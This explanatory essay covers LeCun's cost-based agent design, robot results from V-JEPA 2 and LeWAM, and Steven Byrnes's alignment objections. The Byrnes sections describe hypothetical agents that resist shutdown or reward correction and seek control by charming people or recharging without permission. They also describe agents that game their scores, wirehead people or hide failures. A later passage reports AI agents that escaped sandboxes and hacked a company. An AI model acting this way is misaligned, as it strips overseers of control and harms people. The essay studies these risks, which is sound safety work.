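In the position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) proposed putting the standards into the agent's own objective, so that a harmful action would score badly before the agent took it. A safety filter, by contrast, overrides actions that a separate policy has already chosen. LeCun had not built the agent he proposed.

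### Costs that training cannot change

The proposed agent has six modules.

- Perception estimates the current state of the world from the sensors.
- The world model predicts which states would follow from a sequence of actions.
- The cost module reduces each state to a single number for the agent's "discomfort", which LeCun calls energy.
- The actor looks for the actions with the lowest total cost.
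- A short-term memory stores states and their costs.
- The configurator adjusts the other modules to the task at hand.

To plan, the actor proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the states that would follow, and the cost module adds up their costs. The actor changes the sequence to lower the total cost, and repeats this until it finds nothing much better. The agent carries out the first action or two, observes the result and plans again.

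The cost of a state s has two parts:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

The intrinsic cost, IC, scores the current state. Engineers hard-wire it, and training doesn't change it. The trainable critic, TC, learns to predict future intrinsic costs. Training pairs a past state from memory with the intrinsic cost a little later, and adjusts the critic to reduce the squared difference between its prediction and that cost. Suppose a cup tilted over a laptop has no intrinsic cost yet, but in half of the remembered cases water reached the laptop a second later, at a cost of 10. The critic will learn to predict a cost of 5 for the tilted cup.

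The intrinsic cost is a weighted sum of separate drives. For a robot, LeCun suggests "pain" from excessive force or heat, "hunger" from a low battery, and curiosity. Social drives might include "finding interactions with humans and praises from them rewarding, and finding their pain unpleasant". Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* adds that violating hard-coded behavioural constraints could also cause discomfort. Neither source gives a formula for the social drives.

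LeCun wants the intrinsic cost to be immutable to prevent "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". But the configurator sets the weight of each drive and can change it from task to task. A drive against causing pain would have little effect during a task for which the configurator set its weight near zero.

An agent with this design could also learn norms from people, through behaviour cloning or inverse reinforcement learning. If it inferred an objective from demonstrations, LeCun would put that objective in the critic, the part of the cost that keeps changing.

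### "By design, not by fine-tuning"

In his Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) divided the objective differently, into a task objective and guardrail objectives. The task objective measures how far the predicted outcome is from the goal. The guardrail objectives are immutable terms "that ensure safety", and the planner applies them to every predicted state. If the agent plans at several levels, as it would for a trip to Paris that begins with a taxi to the airport, each level has its own guardrails. LeCun says this makes the system controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning".

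LeCun contrasts this architecture with chatbots. He argues that if each word-like unit a language model outputs has a probability e of leaving the set of correct answers, an answer of n units is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 1 percent, a 100-unit answer is correct 37 percent of the time. The formula assumes that a model never recovers from a mistake, as in the worst case for a car that copies drivers, so it overstates the problem for models that can correct their errors.

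The positive half of the claim is more plausible. An agent that scores its options with a penalty for scalding people has a reason to avoid scalding them, even in situations that no demonstrator ever met. But the penalty applies to predicted latent states, so such a guardrail, like a latent safety filter, can fail when the world model predicts wrongly or the latent state leaves out a relevant fact.

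The planner minimises the guardrail costs together with the task cost, so the guardrails work as penalties rather than constraints unless the designer makes those costs very steep.

The guardrails in LeCun's 2022 design also don't check every action. Planning is slow, so he would have the agent train a fast policy to imitate its own planned actions. Once the agent has learned a skill this way, it can act without using the world model or the cost. The guardrails shaped the plans that the policy imitates, but the policy may depart from that planned behavior in an unfamiliar room.

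### V-JEPA 2 and the goal image

Parts of this design now run on real robots. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), which LeCun co-wrote at Meta, describes a world model trained in two stages. First, an encoder learned from more than a million hours of internet video, much as the original V-JEPA did. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a second network on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm that people steered remotely. This network learned to predict the next latent state from the current one and the arm's movement. The recordings had no labels for reward, task or success, and included failed attempts.

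To give the robot a task, a person supplies a photograph of the desired result. The robot chooses the actions a₁ to a_T that minimise

E = ‖ẑ_T − z_goal‖

where ẑ_T is the latent state that the world model predicts after the last action, and z_goal is the latent state of the photograph. In a timed test, the planner sampled 800 possible movements, kept the ones with the lowest E, sampled again around those, and did this ten times. That took 16 seconds for each movement.

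Assran and colleagues tested the model on robot arms in two laboratories that were not in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a model trained to copy demonstrations. Each figure averages ten trials in each laboratory.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
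| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

These are good results for a robot with no training on the tasks or in the rooms, though a success rate of 80 percent would be too low for handling hot drinks.

E depends only on the predicted end state and the goal. It has no intrinsic cost, critic or guardrails, so how the robot gets to the goal doesn't affect it. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for the robot carrying a cup through a bedroom. Lower scores are better, and a guardrail adds to the score for each step on which the cup is above the sleeper.

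| Path | Distance from the goal image at the end | Steps above the sleeper | Score without a guardrail | Score with a cost of 5 per step | Score with a cost of 0.04 per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across the sleeper | 0.10 | 2 | 0.10 | 10.10 | 0.18 |
| Round the bed | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Without a guardrail, the robot swings the cup across the sleeper because the cup ends up slightly closer to its position in the photograph. A guardrail penalty of 5 per step reverses this choice, but a penalty of 0.04 is too small to outweigh the gain in accuracy.

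The goal image carries some information about side effects. If it shows a dry desk, a puddle on the desk will increase E. But the size of the increase depends on how much the puddle changes the latent state, and a misplaced cushion may change it at least as much.

A person can influence the route by supplying more photographs. For picking up and placing objects, Assran and colleagues gave the robot three photographs in sequence, showing the object in the gripper, then close to its destination, then in place. Somebody could add a photograph of the cup at the foot of the bed. The robot would still choose its own path between photographs.

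The researchers did limit each movement to about 13 centimetres, but only because the model had been trained on few larger ones and might predict them badly. They used the intermediate photographs because the planner could plan only a short way ahead. Such a planner might handle detours poorly even with a guardrail, since going round a bed can mean moving away from the goal first.

### LeWAM and LeCun's company

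Newer systems plan better but have kept much the same objective. In *LeWAM*, Fu, Siebert and colleagues (2026) trained an encoder, a world model and a policy together in one small network. The policy proposes several plans, and the planner adjusts the actions in each to bring the predicted end state closer to the goal image. In ten simulated environments, LeWAM reached the goal 93.5 percent of the time, compared with 50.9 percent for LeWorldModel, an earlier system from a paper LeCun co-wrote. On four tasks with more distant goals, LeWAM averaged 46.2 percent and LeWorldModel 10.9 percent.

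LeWAM's objective has one extra term, a small penalty for moving far from the plans the policy proposed. This affects how the robot reaches its goal. The policy learned from recorded actions, so if the recordings show people carrying cups around beds, the proposed plans will tend to go around them too. But this descriptive norm comes from the recordings, and the rest of the objective pushes only towards the goal image. Some of the training data came from robots moving at random.

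On real robots, Fu and colleagues ran only the policy, without the planner, which is where a guardrail would go. The policy succeeded in 30 of 90 trials across three tasks, about as well as two established methods. The researchers write that physical deployment requires independent safety mechanisms.

In November 2025, after 12 years as Meta's chief AI scientist, LeCun told the company he was leaving. His new company, AMI, is building world models meant to understand the physical world as a child or an animal does, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (Tech Times, 2026) puts AMI's funding at $1.03 billion and reports that recent papers from LeCun's circle show that current models are brittle. V-JEPA 2 and LeWAM, which are not AMI products, show how far the published work has come. Researchers have built the perception, the world model and the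 actor, but the intrinsic cost that was supposed to make the agent considerate has only been described, in a few phrases of a paper.

### Byrnes's objection: drives that favour control

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023) that it would be very hard to turn those phrases into a working cost function. His objection concerns agents far more capable than V-JEPA 2, which could reason about people and invent technology.

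Selfish drives can give an agent a reason to seek more control over its situation, because control helps it keep its cost low. Suppose engineers implement hunger as a cost for a low battery. If the agent works out that people might not recharge it, it can lower its expected cost by charming them or by arranging to recharge without permission. An agent with a cost for pain has a similar reason to prevent people from hurting it, and a curious agent has a reason to stop them from keeping it somewhere dull. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, because very different goals make the same means useful.

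Engineers could leave these drives out, but Byrnes thinks an agent may need curiosity to learn at all. The problem also isn't specific to those three drives, since an agent that wants to design a better solar cell can't do so if somebody switches it off. He doesn't think treating the agent well would be enough either, because people without a conscience also feel hunger and pain, and kindness towards them doesn't reliably make them kind.

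V-JEPA 2 has no such incentive in practice, because its planner looks only a few movements ahead and its objective is only to match the photograph. The argument applies only to agents that plan far enough ahead, and understand people well enough, to include gaining control among their options.

### Byrnes's objection: the prosociality score

The second part is about the social drives, which would have to counteract the selfish ones. LeCun did not explain how to implement them, so Byrnes guesses at a method.

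1. Record video from the robot's camera while it does more or less anything.
2. Have people rate the frames from 1 to 10 on five questions: whether the robot is interacting with humans, whether it is in their company, whether they are experiencing joy, whether someone is praising it and whether someone is in pain.
3. Combine the ratings into one score, with pain counting against it.
4. Train a network to predict this score for any frame.
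5. Freeze the network and build it into the intrinsic cost.

One problem is that the score measures signs of welfare rather than welfare itself. In Byrnes's example, an AI straps people into beds and keeps them on a heroin drip, and they thank it continually in their delirium. The scene has company, interaction, apparent joy, praise and no pain. Byrnes doesn't claim the agent would necessarily seek this out, but he sees no strong reason to expect it wouldn't seek out something similar.

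The network also has to generalise from the rated frames to scenes unlike any of them. The critic then has to generalise from the costs the agent has met so far to the costs of plans nobody has tried. Both will sometimes be wrong, like any learned function. According to Byrnes, the errors are dangerous because the agent's own search selects for them. The planner picks whichever plan scores best, and a plan can score well because it is good or because the score is wrong. He imagines an agent that likes watching films of happy people, starts editing its own films, and finds that a certain odd texture raises the score far above anything a real person could produce.

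The more plans an agent considers, the more likely it is to act on an error in its values. Suppose the score is so much too favourable to one plan in 1,000 that the planner will choose such a plan whenever it is among the candidates. An agent that considers ten plans has a 1 percent chance of including one. If it considers 1,000, the chance is 63 percent. V-JEPA 2 scores 8,000 candidates before each movement. The chance would be more than 99.9 percent if these were independent, but they aren't, because later rounds sample near earlier ones.

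This mechanism doesn't need a very intelligent agent. The simulated hand learned by trial and error to appear to grasp an object, and its raters mistook this for a real grasp. Hegde, Popov and colleagues (2026) report a version of the same problem in planning in *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model*. (Their NVIDIA system is also called LeWAM but is a different one.) When their planner searched freely over actions, it tended to find plans that reached the goal only in the world model's mistaken predictions, and the robot then failed in the simulator. They attribute this partly to the small number of demonstrations. The search exploited errors in the world model rather than in a score for human welfare, but it did so in the way Byrnes describes.

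Hegde and colleagues got better results by restricting the search to actions that the trained policy could produce. Byrnes considers a similar remedy, a penalty for straying from familiar situations, and thinks it may have merit. But he worries that the obvious versions would stop an agent from learning new things or doing research. That would be a serious problem for an AI scientist, but a much smaller one for a robot that carries cups.

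### A fixed cost and a changing representation

One reader replied to Byrnes that the intrinsic cost would take latent states as input, not raw video. LeCun's paper supports this, since its cost module takes the state that perception estimates or the world model predicts. A cost that treats "this person is smiling in a film" and "this person is smiling" as different states would be harder to fool with a strange texture.

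Byrnes accepts that this might reduce the first generalisation problem but doesn't think it would remove it, and the problem with the critic is unchanged. Labelling could also become harder, because a latent state may record how the agent is interpreting a scene as well as what is in it. If someone feels physically well but is distressed, labellers would want to assign a low cost to the first fact and a high cost to the second, and they would have to find out which one a given set of numbers represents.

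He also asks how a fixed cost function can keep working when the representation it takes as input changes. Suppose a latent state consists of two numbers, the first measuring how happy a person looks and the second how full a cup is. The intrinsic cost is 1 minus the first number, so a happy person with a nearly empty cup, at (0.9, 0.1), gives a cost of 0.1. If further training swaps the two numbers in both the encoder and the predictor, the predictions stay just as accurate, so self-supervised learning does not penalize the swap. But the same scene is now (0.1, 0.9), and its cost has risen to 0.9. The agent would start filling cups to lower its cost, even though the formula for that cost had not changed. Real training would more likely shift the meanings gradually, which might be harder to notice.

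Existing systems avoid this by not learning while they act. Assran and colleagues froze V-JEPA 2's encoder before they trained it to predict a robot's movements, and LeWAM's networks are fixed by the time it plans. Engineers could add a cost computed from either system's latent states without its meaning changing later. But LeCun's agent is meant to keep adjusting its world model as it encounters new things, which is a large part of the design's appeal.

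Another reader suggested a compromise, changing the world model slowly enough for the critic, the agent's human supervisors and their inspection tools to keep up. This reader thought the upper levels of the model might have to stay nearly constant for five years at a time. The reader also proposed training separate networks to translate latent states into text that people can check, so that language would again be a means of supervision. Both ideas seem workable for a household robot. Engineers could retest its cost functions with each new version of the encoder, much as they already would for a safety filter.

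### Engineering and human nature

LeCun answers such worries by arguing that safety comes from engineering. He has pointed out that engineers make turbojets, cars and rockets reliable by continually refining them, and that nobody simply "solves" their safety. On this view, guardrails may well be faulty at first, and people will fix the faults as they appear.

LeCun still held this view in October 2026. In July, AI agents from OpenAI had hacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that such incidents are "totally preventable" and come from poor oversight and system design. He said the sandboxes meant to contain the agents were leaky, and the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". This fits his belief that behaviour follows from the objective people set. But an agent that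 does exactly what people ask, by means they never thought to rule out, is also close to what Byrnes worries about.

Byrnes doesn't dispute that trial and error can help, but he objects to leaving the problem until later. If researchers learn how to build a capable agent of this kind before they learn what to put in its intrinsic cost, they may publish a method for building agents that pursue their own interests without knowing how to build agents that care about people. He compares this to breeding a new intelligent species and treating its attitude to humans as one detail among many. Refinement works well when failures are visible and people survive them, as when a robot spills Skittles, but less well when an agent has learned to hide its failures.

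A third reply is that humans have selfish drives too, and most people are kind at least some of the time, so a cost function that produces kindness must be possible. Byrnes often uses this argument himself. He has guessed that the human counterpart of the intrinsic cost would take hundreds or perhaps a few thousand lines of code, but nobody knows what that code is. It also might not be enough, because kindness might depend on growing up in a human body, among other people and at human speed, which engineers can't easily arrange for a robot.

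The human example makes it likely that the problem of specifying social drives has a solution, but it doesn't show LeCun how to write one down. The phrase "finding their pain unpleasant" describes the result engineers would need without explaining how to produce it.

### Rewards that people can revise

The argument is no longer only about LeCun's design. In April 2025 Byrnes used almost the same title for a post about "The Era of Experience", an essay by David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading reinforcement learning researchers. Silver and Sutton expect AI agents to learn mainly from their own experience, with rewards based on measurements of the world, such as a user's heart rate or exam results. They suggest that people could correct a bad reward function as they notice its effects.

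LeCun wants the opposite, a cost that nobody can alter. Byrnes's reasoning about hunger raises problems for both approaches. A capable agent earning a high reward has a reason to prevent people from changing how they calculate the reward, just as it has a reason to keep its battery charged. An immutable cost removes that conflict, since there is no correction to resist. But if the engineers have overlooked something, such as the difference between a contented person and a sedated one, the agent will keep overlooking it until somebody manages to switch the agent off.
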